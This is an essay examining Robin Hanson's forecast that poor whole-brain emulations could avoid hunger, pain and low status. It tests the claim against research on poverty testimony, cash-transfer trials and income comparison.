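# Would poor digital emulations suffer the harms of poverty without hunger, pain or loss of status?

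## The forecast of poor but comfortable emulated workers

A whole brain emulation is a working computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls these models "ems", and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy in which they do most of the work. Because anyone with spare hardware could copy an em, Hanson expects ems to multiply until most of them earn a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of staying in existence. That cost is mostly food and shelter for a human, but mainly computer rental, energy and cooling for an em. Hanson argues that this kind of poverty need not hurt as human poverty does. The economist Bryan Caplan replies that whoever controls the ems could hurt them on purpose to make them work.

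### What an emulation is

Hanson developed the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he still called ems "uploads". He compared making one to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers might copy a brain while knowing only how its small parts, such as cells and synapses, respond to signals. They would take one person's brain apart, record each part, its state and its connections, and run a model built from that record.

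*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both give the same outputs as the original, but an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, while a simulation can use any means. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

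By late 2026, researchers had only partly emulated the brain of a fruit fly. In March the startup Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and the virtual fly walked, cleaned its head and ate. The model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Much of it rested on assumption. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the modellers took the connections and the number of contacts from a map, but gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each one. In September Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a complete wiring map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The largest piece of human brain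 mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, Zanichelli and colleagues report. Stanford plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, but its scientists will spend five years collecting the data it depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons writes that he thinks a human brain is likely to run on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

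That timing is a problem for the forecast, because Hanson supposes that artificial intelligence built by other means will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for them. According to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, it is very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain before general AI exists, and a single em running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end data-centre chips. Such an em would cost far more than the worker it replaced. These points make an em economy less likely ever to arrive, but they have much less bearing on how ems would fare in one.

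### Why copying would push wages down

Suppose hardware for one em rents for 100 a year, including energy and cooling, and an em who works as a contract lawyer earns 150. (The lawyer comes from Hanson's essay, but the figures are only illustrative.) Whoever pays for another copy of her spends 100 and gets work worth 150, so it pays to keep making copies. Each copy needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. If she has no money, she can borrow the cost of her hardware and repay the loan from the 50 a year left over. Hanson argues that the original might agree to a copy even on those terms, as long as she thought the copy's life worth living.

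Each extra lawyer brings the wage down. Economists put this down to diminishing returns, and Epoch AI, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, sets out the same reasoning for human wages after general AI, using a standard formula for output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is a measure of productivity, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to one or less. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. Since a is below one, the wage falls as L grows if K stays fixed. Suppose a is one half and 1,000 lawyers earn 150 each. With 1,440 lawyers the wage is 125, and a new copy still has 25 left after paying her rent of 100. With 2,250 lawyers the wage is 100, and copying stops because the next copy could not pay her rent. The lawyers' total earnings have risen from 150,000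 to 225,000, but each lawyer earns a third less than before.

The example holds capital fixed. If machines, offices and clients multiplied as fast as the lawyers, the wage might not fall at all. Hanson's forecast therefore requires ems to multiply faster than wealth grows. He thinks they would, since their number could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them and investors could pay for it. Human populations grow far more slowly, which helps explain why wealth per person has risen over the last few centuries.

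Many lawyers would refuse to make copies for a wage of 100. Hanson allows that wages could stop falling early, at the point where no capable em thinks another copy worth making, but he expects selection to erode this limit. Suppose a cautious lawyer will not copy herself for less than 140 and a hardy one will do so for 105. The hardy lawyer's copies keep multiplying until the wage falls to 105, and the cautious lawyer drops out of the market before then. The population fills up with people "who value life even when life is hard", and investors speed this up by seeking them out. There is a firmer limit below that, where a cut in living standards would harm an em's work so much that she could not afford even the lower standard.

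The book gives a looser estimate than the essay. Once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, an em who needs 100 to exist could earn up to 400. At 400, she would have three quarters of her pay to spare and would be poor only by comparison with people in rich countries today. Hanson still calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

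Talent would not keep an em's wages high. Brilliant lawyers earn a premium now because there are few of them, and copying would make them as plentiful as anybody else. Hanson's forecast requires that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other, according to a passage from his book that Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016). Governments could also restrict copying, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

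### How the poor copies became comfortable

Hanson has predicted falling wages for more than thirty years, but his view of how the workers would live has changed a good deal. In *Down and Out in Nanoland* (1990), a message to an online discussion group, he expected most copies to live at the edge of poverty, with most of their capital tied up in their own bodies. They would spend most of their time watching their money, for fear of bankruptcy and erasure. They would have to accept "alien and harsh working conditions to survive", and many would die anyway.

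The 1994 essay is milder. Life for the copies may be hard or short, but they value it. Hanson suggests that uploads might relax in virtual reality if it did not cost too much. He also expects competition to eliminate "frills", meaning any consumption that does not raise long-run productivity enough to cover its cost. In his 2016 forecast, virtual reality is the normal setting for both work and leisure, and its leisure settings offer ems "spectacular comfort, beauty, and artistry". He was still presenting the forecast in 2026, in a recorded talk under the book's title, *The Age of EM*.

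Emulated workers could lose their frills and still be comfortable only if comfort were very cheap or made them work better. If deleting a pleasant virtual room saved a tenth of the hardware rent, a landlord who kept the room would face competitors who deleted it. It would probably save less than that, because a single graphics chip can already draw good scenery for a video game, while the LessWrong estimate for a brain is thousands of chips. Company would be more expensive. Hanson notes that filling a virtual scene with intelligent characters would usually cost far too much, so an em who wanted someone to talk to would need other ems with time to spare.

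### What poor ems "need not suffer"

Caplan reproduced the main passage on em poverty in his review for the economics site Econlib. According to the passage, poor ems spend a large fraction of their time working, but they need not suffer "physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime, hard labor, or sudden unexpected death".

Most of the list follows from having no biological body. An em has no stomach to fill and nothing for a virus to infect, and its virtual office has dirt only if somebody draws it. Ems avoid hard labour because machines do the heavy work, and Hanson adds that automation would leave most jobs at least modestly challenging to the mind. Backups protect them from unexpected death. Hanson reckons that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so that an em in an accident would lose only a few minutes of memory. Planned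 endings would still be common, since he also expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task.

Ems might still suffer exhaustion. A simulated body need never ache, but Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, and the mental fatigue that follows ten hours of work on contracts arises in the brain, which the emulation is supposed to copy faithfully.

He also claims in the same passage that poor ems would avoid much of the pain of low status, because most of the people around them would be poor too. He adds that they could have very good entertainment in their free time and look forward to "a comfortable indefinite retirement" once younger ems had overtaken them at work.

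Ems can retire cheaply by running slowly, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. An em that costs 100 a year at human speed costs 0.1 a year at a thousandth of that speed. A year of the retiree's own experience still costs 100, but the cost is spread over a thousand calendar years, so the saving comes from giving investments longer to grow. Hanson partly acknowledges the risk of this when he writes that the instability of em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to last. He thinks the em era might be over in a year or two, in which case a retiree at a thousandth of human speed would live through less than a day of it and then depend on the goodwill of whatever came next.

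Hanson also points out that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would find this comforting about a child's future. He is right, because how common a condition is has no bearing on how bad it is. Hanson's case therefore has to rest on the list.

### Capacity and occasion for pain

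A human brain receives signals of injury from nerves. An em's brain would get the corresponding signals from a program, and if the program never sends the signals of an empty stomach or a burnt hand, the em never feels hungry or burnt. The circuits that would have responded are still there, because an emulation by definition has the same internal causal processes as the original. Hanson's ems therefore keep the capacity for pain but no longer face many of the circumstances that cause it.

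Engineers probably could not remove the capacity as well if, as Hanson assumes, brains are still poorly understood when ems arrive and nobody can reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working.

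His scenarios depend on ems being able to suffer. In 1994 he warned that somebody could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and that pirates might turn stolen copies into millions of tortured slaves. In the book, most ems fear the theft of their minds because the stolen copies could be enslaved and tortured.

Much human pain has no bodily cause. Grief, boredom, humiliation and dread come from what a person knows, remembers and wants, and an em would know, remember and want the same things as the person it came from. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that programmers can write desires into ordinary software, whereas ems inherit theirs. Switching off the pain signals in an em's simulated body would not prevent such suffering.

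Whoever switched off an em's hunger and pain can switch them on again. Caplan asks why the makers of ems would not use hunger, pain and the threat of death to motivate them, and carry out the threats often enough to be believed. He argues that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution made them work hard.

### Three questions in one phrase

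Hanson's "need not suffer" is a claim about what is possible. Elsewhere in the book he goes further and writes that ems in virtual reality will "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain", a sentence quoted in Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Most of the disagreement is about whether ems would avoid these harms or merely could, and it involves three questions.

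- Can anyone remove the harms of poverty from a poor worker's life? Hunger and sickness look easy. Insecurity, shame and dependence on other people may not be, and it matters how much of what poor people suffer is of that kind.
- Would those in control remove them? A cheap remedy is no use to an em whose owner gains by withholding it. Hanson himself leaves the matter open: in an exchange that Caplan published on Econlib (2016), he says he was careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be.
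- Is what remains still a harm? An em who is never hungry or in pain may still work most of her waking hours, own next to nothing, and end when the job does.

These questions arise only if emulations can feel, which the rest of the inquiry assumes. Hanson avoided the issue in 1994 by observing that an upload must act as if it feels, because it acts like the original brain, and so many people will believe it does. Caplan thinks the book tacitly assumes that emulations can feel, which he doubts. "But why would mere simulations be conscious, anyway?" he asks in a second, shorter assessment for Econlib (2016). If they are conscious, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish".

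## What poor people say poverty does to them, and what cash trials add

Most of the harms that Hanson says poor ems need not suffer are bodily. Poor people name these harms when researchers ask them what poverty is like, but they also name many that have little to do with the body. An em in a flawless virtual body could still suffer those.

### What poor people name as harms

The largest effort to ask poor people what poverty does to them was the World Bank's Voices of the Poor project. Its volume *Crying Out for Change* (2000), by Deepa Narayan, Robert Chambers and colleagues, draws on discussions that local teams held in 1999 with about 20,000 poor people in 23 countries. The teams asked small groups to describe a good life and a bad life in their own terms. The book sorts the answers into ten dimensions of "powerlessness and illbeing". One is physical and covers hunger, exhaustion and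 sickness. The other nine are precarious livelihoods, isolated and risky places to live, unequal relations between men and women, discrimination, lack of security, abuse by more powerful people, institutions that shut poor people out, weak organisations of their own, and a lack of education, skills and confidence.

A later study gave poor people a share in the analysis as well. For Bray, De Laat and colleagues (2019), in *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and the University of Oxford set up research teams in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 1,091 people who joined the discussion groups, 665 were adults and children in poverty. The rest were academics and practitioners, meaning people who work in poor communities. Each kind of participant met separately at first, so that poor people could form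 their own account before professionals challenged it, and each team then merged the three accounts. The six countries produced about 70 dimensions between them. In September 2018, 32 delegates spent a week reducing these to nine that all six countries shared:

- Core experience: disempowerment, the struggle to survive and resist, and suffering that is physical, mental and emotional.
- Relations with others: institutional maltreatment, bad treatment by other people, and skills and contributions that nobody values.
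- Privations: too little decent work, an income that is both low and unreliable, and a lack of the goods and services that a decent life requires.

Bray and colleagues use "disempowerment" to mean a lack of control, and a dependence on others, that come from having very few choices. Women who sell food at a Tanzanian fish market reported that some male customers demand sex and stop buying from sellers who refuse. Institutional maltreatment includes rules that harm poor people as well as officials who humiliate them. In one Tanzanian village, a man who takes a goat to auction pays a tax, then pays another on the way home if nobody buys the goat.

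Some of this testimony closely fits an em's position. A poor person in France described staying in somebody else's home as having "a sword of Damocles" overhead. An em who doesn't own her hardware is always in a similar position. French participants also wrote that dependence is most extreme when a need is critical and survival depends on other people. An em on a subsistence wage has far fewer needs than a poor human, but she cannot exist for a moment without hardware.

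To the delegates' surprise, the national lists came out alike even though hunger is much more common in Tanzania and Bangladesh than in France. This suggests that powerlessness and bad treatment do not depend on hunger, because people who usually have enough to eat report them too. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the delegates had met to find common ground, and a week of merging 70 dimensions into nine would make any six countries look more alike. There was also hunger in the rich countries. A British participant said that people on low pay have to rely on food banks, and an American did not know where the next meal would come from.

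### Satisfied with food and still worried

For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the street. On average, they were slightly dissatisfied with life as a whole but satisfied with particular areas of it. A blog post, *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), quotes the scores, on a scale from 1 to 3. Life as a whole scored 1.93, compared with 2.43 among students at Calcutta University. Food scored 2.55, family 2.50 and income, the lowest of the areas, 2.12. Since every area scored above the midpoint but life as a whole scored below it, the list of areas may have left out something that mattered, such as safety or control.

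The same two psychologists then compared homeless people in India and the United States. For *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2006), they interviewed 67 pavement dwellers in Calcutta, 78 homeless people in Fresno, California, and 41 residents of Dignity Village, a self-governed tent camp in Portland, Oregon. The pavement dwellers lived on about $24 a month, while the Americans had roughly $270 in Portland and $358 in Fresno, including benefits. Groups with lower incomes reported higher life satisfaction. On a scale from 5 to 35, where 20 is neutral, the averages were 22.2 in Calcutta, 17.3 in Dignity Village and 14.1 in Fresno.

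Food was among the things that all three groups rated well. The pavement dwellers in Calcutta gave it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for housing, 3.0 for privacy and 3.3 for health. Abolishing hunger would improve something they already rated highly, but the high rating does not show that hunger did them little harm. Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that people with very low expectations may be pleased with any food, or that hungry people enjoy whatever they get to eat.

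A person can also be satisfied with life and still feel bad much of the time. People in all three groups reported worry more often than joy, and the pavement dwellers also reported sadness more often than joy. Ems might likewise say on a questionnaire that they are satisfied, even if a record of their moods showed that they often felt bad.

The pavement dwellers' advantage over the Americans was mostly in their relationships. They rated family life at 5.9 out of 7, against 4.3 and 4.4 in the American groups, and those who shared their patch of pavement with more people tended to be more satisfied. Biswas-Diener and Diener think good relationships may protect people from some of the psychological harm of poverty, and note that homeless families in Calcutta tend to stay together, whereas homeless Americans are often estranged from theirs. The comparison cannot prove this, because the groups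 also differed in culture, histories of drug use and abuse, and who interviewed them. If relationships do protect people, ems could lose that protection. A copy made for a short job would remember a husband and children, but she might never see them, and they might not regard her as the person they knew.

### What happens when poor people get money

Interviews cannot show how much distress a shortage of money causes, because illness or a broken marriage can make a person both poor and unhappy. Cash trials avoid this problem by giving money to randomly chosen poor people and comparing them with others who got little or nothing.

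In poorer countries, cash transfers help a little. McGuire and Kaiser, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Cash Transfers*, pooled 45 studies of 116,999 people, not all of them randomised, with an average follow-up of two years. The effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.13 for well-being and 0.07 for mental health. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.13 would move a person from the middle of the group without cash to a point above about 55 per cent of that group.

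In *Do cash transfers alleviate common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries?*, Wollburg, Steinert and colleagues (2023) used only randomised trials, 17 in total, with 26,794 participants. Cash reduced depression and anxiety by 0.10 standard deviations. Two to nine years after the payments stopped, the reduction was 0.05 and could have been due to chance. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effects may be smaller.

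Payments without conditions reduced depression and anxiety more than payments that required something of the recipient, such as sending children to school. Wollburg and colleagues warn that the evidence for this difference is still limited, but it is consistent with what poor people say about dependence, since a conditional payment gives somebody else control over how the recipient lives.

These effects are small partly because the transfers are small. McGuire and Kaiser found that larger transfers had larger effects. Most recipients were still poor after receiving the money, so the trials measure the effect of having somewhat more money, which is much smaller than the full harm of poverty.

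Ems would gain nothing from food, so it would help to know whether cash works by feeding people or by relieving their worries. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi. After 17 months, carers in the households that received cash were more satisfied with life and more likely to expect a better future. The researchers tested whether consumption, food security, resilience or hopefulness explained the gain, and none did on its own. In South Africa, *The effect of cash transfers on mental health* (Ohrnberger, Anselmi and colleagues, 2020) followed 4,535 poor adults over four survey waves and found that part of a child grant's benefit to mental health came through physical health and lifestyle. Ems cannot fall ill, so they would not gain that part. This result is less secure because the study relied on survey data and statistical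 adjustment instead of a lottery.

Results from rich countries are weaker. Romero and colleagues (2021) put the average psychological effect at 0.067 standard deviations there, against 0.115 in poorer countries, though part of the gap arises because the two sets of programmes differ. The recent American trials are more discouraging than that average:

| Trial | Payment | Follow-up | Result for well-being |
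|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month for three years, against $50 a month | Three years | Stress fell a good deal, but not for long; no gain in mental health after the first year |
| Jaroszewicz and colleagues | $2,000 or $500 once, against nothing | 1, 6 and 15 weeks | No gain |
| Baby's First Years | A larger monthly sum to new mothers, against a smaller one | One year | No difference in distress, hope or sense of agency |

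The OpenResearch trial paid 1,000 low-income adults the larger sum from November 2020 and compared them with 2,000 who got $50. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) report that food security also improved only briefly, and that they can rule out even small effects on many outcomes. In *How effective is more money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues divided 5,243 poor Americans between their three groups. For the median participant, $2,000 was two months of household income. Experts and members of the public had predicted that the money would help. The results from Baby's First Years come from *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programmes. Landry (2024) reviewed American pilots lasting nine months to three years and likewise found limited signs of better physical or mental health.

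Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, blames the pandemic for the fading of mental health benefits in cash trials. In *Reports of UBI's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* he points to Stockton, California, where recipients of $500 a month had better mental health than the control group after the first year. The difference disappeared in the second year, after Covid arrived. His explanation does not fit the OpenResearch trial very well, because its payments began in the middle of the pandemic and the benefits came early, then faded as the pandemic eased.

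Another explanation is that money improves health only when people cannot meet basic needs. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* attributes this argument to the economists Best, Lobel and Pinho Neto (2026), who studied an expansion of Brazil's Bolsa Família payments to the extremely poor. It would help explain why cash does more in Malawi than in the United States. It would also support Hanson's view, because ems do not need food or medicine and so would not have the unmet needs that make cash valuable to the very poor.

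Poor Americans report powerlessness, worry and bad treatment, and an extra $12,000 a year for three years did not lastingly improve their mental health. This could also mean that money does little to relieve such harms, or only that temporary payments do little, since a recipient who knows when they will stop still lacks financial security. No trial has tested Hanson's proposal, which is to leave people poor but remove their bodily needs.

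### Whether scarcity taxes thinking

Some poor people say that poverty stops them thinking. A French participant told Bray and colleagues, "There are days when I can't think any more", and blamed too much misfortune and grief. A Bolivian participant said that people without food have no strength to work and no ideas. Ems would not go hungry, but misfortune and grief could still stop them thinking. Their employers would have a reason to care, because a lawyer who cannot concentrate on a contract does less valuable work.

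Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues argued in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013) that worrying about money uses up mental capacity. They asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall to imagine paying for a car repair, then tested their reasoning and attention. When the imagined repair cost $1,500 instead of $150, poorer shoppers did worse, but richer ones did not. In India, they tested 464 sugarcane farmers before the harvest, when money was short, and again after it. The farmers did better on the second test.

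Attempts to confirm the idea have had mixed results. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) tested poor Americans shortly before or after payday and found no difference in cognitive performance. In an earlier experiment by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir (2012), players who had few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of attention than players who had many. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity and found that some of the results held up well while others clearly failed.

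The trial by Jaroszewicz and colleagues tests more directly whether scarcity impairs thinking, because it changed how much money people had. It found no improvement in cognitive capacity at any point up to 15 weeks. Overall, the evidence that scarcity measurably impairs thinking is weak. If worrying about rent makes an em unhappy but not noticeably worse at her work, her employer has little to gain by relieving the worry.

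### Which harms Hanson's conditions would remove

Hanson's conditions are a simulated body that need not feel hunger or fall ill, cheap and pleasant virtual surroundings, frequent backups, and neighbours who are mostly just as poor. The table below shows how those conditions affect the harms that poor people report. A harm is marked "untouched" if the conditions do nothing about it, even though not every em would necessarily suffer it.

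| Reported harm | What changes for a poor em | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and poor food | She has no stomach, and no program need send hunger signals | Removed |
| Illness and lack of health care | She has no biological body to fall ill | Removed |
| Cold, dirty or overcrowded housing | A pleasant virtual room costs little | Removed |
| Heavy or dangerous labour | Machines do the heavy work, and backups limit what an accident can destroy | Removed |
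| Shame and stigma | Most neighbours are equally poor, but richer ems and humans still exist | Perhaps removed |
| Exclusion from social life | She needs no fare or good clothes, but company takes up other ems' working time | Perhaps removed |
| Separation from family | Other copies of her may act as relatives, but her remembered family may be out of reach | Perhaps removed |
| Unrecognised skills | Investors copy her because of her skills, though they may not respect her for them | Perhaps removed |
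| Powerlessness | Whoever controls the hardware decides whether she runs | Untouched |
| Insecurity and worry about money | Her pay barely covers her rent, and a backup does not pay it | Untouched |
| Lack of time | She works perhaps twelve hours a day | Untouched |
| Exploitation at work | An employer can easily replace her with another copy | Untouched |
| Bad treatment by institutions | Her surroundings have no effect on rules or officials | Untouched |

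An em's insecurity depends heavily on its exact wage. Suppose again that hardware costs 100 a year. An em who earns 110 and spends nothing on anything else needs ten years to save a year's hardware costs. An em who earns 400, the top of the range in Hanson's book, needs four months. The better-paid em could survive a spell without work, while the other would be in much the same position as the anxious copies in Hanson's 1990 forecast.

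Testimony is good evidence that these harms matter to human minds, and an em's mind would be a copy of one. It is much weaker evidence of how badly each harm would hurt on its own because, as Bray and colleagues stress, people typically experience the nine dimensions together. In one of their examples, some Tanzanian pupils left their shirts untucked to hide torn shorts and a lack of underwear, and a teacher who did not know the reason punished them for it. Decent clothes would have prevented both the shame and the punishment. Removing bodily needs might likewise weaken harms that the table lists as untouched. A worker who cannot starve has one less reason to accept a bad job, although an em who refuses work still has to pay for her hardware.

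The people who gave this testimony may also differ from the ems who would fill the market. The hardy minds that Hanson expects selection to favour might feel insecurity or long hours less than most people do. But they would remember being human. French participants distinguished people born into poverty, who have nothing to compare it with, from people who fall into it and can compare it with their earlier lives. An em copied from a successful lawyer would remember the lawyer's house, salary and standing, so she might compare her life with the lawyer's as well as with those of her equally poor neighbours.

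## Whether being poor hurts less where nearly everyone is poor

Hanson expects that having equally poor neighbours would spare an em the pain of low status. He may well be right if she compares herself mainly with those neighbours, but she could also compare herself with richer ems, with humans or with her own past.

### Shame and what it costs to avoid it

Adam Smith thought that people fear poverty mainly because of what others will think of them. He observes in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, reprinted by Econlib 2023) that even the lowest-paid labourer could afford food, clothes, a house and a family, with a little left over for luxuries. He concludes that people chase riches "chiefly from this regard to the sentiments of mankind". He also thought that nothing was as mortifying as having to show one's distress to people who cannot imagine half of it.

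Like Smith's labourer, a poor em has her basic needs met and little to spare. If Smith was right about the labourer, shame may be a large part of what is still bad about the em's position. But her neighbours could easily imagine her distress, because they would share it.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) Smith added that what people are ashamed to lack depends on custom. A respectable day labourer in most of Europe would have been ashamed to go out without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. In Scotland, walking barefoot was a disgrace for poor men but not for poor women. The barefoot women are a good example of what Hanson has in mind.

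In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), the British sociologist Peter Townsend counted people as poor if they could not afford the diet, activities and living conditions usual in their society. His signs of deprivation included going without a week's holiday or a regular Sunday roast. The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) that this confuses poverty with inequality. People in a famine are poor even if everyone is equally hungry, and someone who can buy one Cadillac a day is not poor just because the neighbours can buy two. Sen argued that poverty is absolute when measured by what people can do, such as eat properly or appear in public without shame, but that the goods they need for this vary from place to place. Townsend replied in 1985 that Sen focused too much on individuals, and that society shapes even the need for food, since people's work affects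 how much they must eat.

An em who lives as most ems do is not poor by Townsend's definition, unless her society includes rich humans. By Sen's definition, she escapes one part of poverty if she can afford whatever ems need to appear respectable. Virtual clothes would cost almost nothing, so the em equivalent of the linen shirt is more likely to be speed. An em can save money by running at half her colleagues' speed, but she then hears them talk twice as fast. She must match their speed to join the conversation, and pay more if they speed up. Hanson suggests in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that ems whose incomes fall could stay free by running more slowly. Their slowness would also show others that they were poor.

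Sen's view implies that people can feel shame even where the whole community is poor, if they lack something the community expects them to have. Robert Walker and colleagues (2013) found such shame among poor people in all seven countries where they conducted interviews, from Norway to Uganda, although what counted as poverty differed enormously. Where nearly everyone is poor, the things a person needs to be respectable may cost less, but some people will still be unable to afford them.

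### Learning what other people earn

For *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer took a national survey that interviewed about 10,000 Americans in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched it to average earnings in each person's area. He reports that, among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. The link was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours.

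Luttmer found this pattern in areas of roughly 150,000 people each, but it changes on a smaller scale. If it held everywhere, halving everybody's income would make nobody less happy, which goes further than Hanson's claim. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used Gallup surveys to compare the effect of incomes in a person's postal district with that of incomes across the whole metropolitan area. Having rich people nearby was associated with greater well-being, and having rich people further off with less. Envy is only one possible reason, since rich neighbours can pay for better public services and a rich region can push up the cost of living. Higher living costs would affect an em even if she envied no one, because richer ems who wanted more hardware would raise her rent.

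An experiment at the University of California came closer to isolating comparison. In 2008 a newspaper put the pay of every state employee online. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses to tell them about the website, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent. They describe a worker's satisfaction with this formula, leaving out individual taste:

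S = u(w) + v(w − m)

Here w is the worker's own wage, m is the wage she compares it with, u is her satisfaction with the pay itself, and v is the feeling she gets from the comparison. If she earns exactly what her comparison group earns, v is zero. In these terms, Hanson's claim is that w will be close to m for most poor ems. That would remove the pain of comparison, but u(w) would still be low if low pay is bad in itself.

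The main results come from 6,411 employees. Among those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. It did not make those who earned more than the median more satisfied. Equal pay would therefore spare lower-paid workers a harm without depriving higher-paid workers of a matching pleasure, which supports Hanson's argument.

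A tenth of a standard deviation is close to the gain in well-being that McGuire and Kaiser found from cash transfers in poorer countries, although job satisfaction is much narrower than well-being. This figure is an average over everyone who got the email, most of whom never acted on it. Card and colleagues calculate that the effect could be up to 3.6 times as large for people who visited the website because of the email. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who care about pay may have been more likely to reply. However, the researchers found no sign that the email changed the mix of people who answered.

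The finding that a worker's rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap is awkward for Hanson. Most of the harm fell on the lowest-paid quarter of each department. Ems earning 100 and 101 a year would be almost equally poor, but one would still rank below the other. Only identical pay would remove this difference in rank. Copies of one lawyer doing the same job might well have identical pay, but pay would still vary across the em economy.

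Norway's tax records had long been public, but few people looked at them until 2001, when they became easy to search online. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), Ricardo Perez-Truglia used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. He also checked whether the effect was larger among people with better internet access, as it should be if putting the records online was the cause. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent.

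The website didn't alter anyone's income, so the change came from what people knew about each other. This is good evidence that low status can hurt people who have enough to eat. It also suggests that ems would suffer less from low status if they never learned what others earned. But the gap existed before the records went online, and most of it cannot be due to the website.

### Communities with little money

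Both of those studies took place in rich societies with large differences in pay. Hanson's claim is about a society where nearly everyone is poor, and the closest human evidence comes from villages that use little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) drew on 2,966 interviews at 19 sites on five continents. Many of the people were Indigenous, and all the communities lived largely by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Most sites had an estimated income of under $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and four sites scored above 8, as high as the richest countries.

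Wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how satisfied people said they were. Wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. Something about the villages mattered far more than money, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support, trust and contact with nature. The study shows that people with little money can be satisfied, but it doesn't show that equality is the reason, because the researchers could not tell whether living among richer people made anyone less satisfied.

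Not every such community is so contented. The lowest site average was 5.1, and *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral. The villagers also depend less on cash than an em does. Only 64 per cent of the households that Galbraith and colleagues surveyed received any cash during the study, because they got much of their living directly from land and water. An em has no such fallback, so a low income is a greater threat to her.

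People rate their lives much lower in countries where most people are poor. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Pritchard On Liberal Happiness* points out that people in Burundi, where output per head is about $1,000 a year, rate their lives at 3 to 4 out of 10, while Americans answer 6 to 7. If only rank within a country mattered, the two averages should be about the same. But Burundians also suffer from hunger and disease, and Hanson's ems would not, so the gap overstates how much low income would harm an em.

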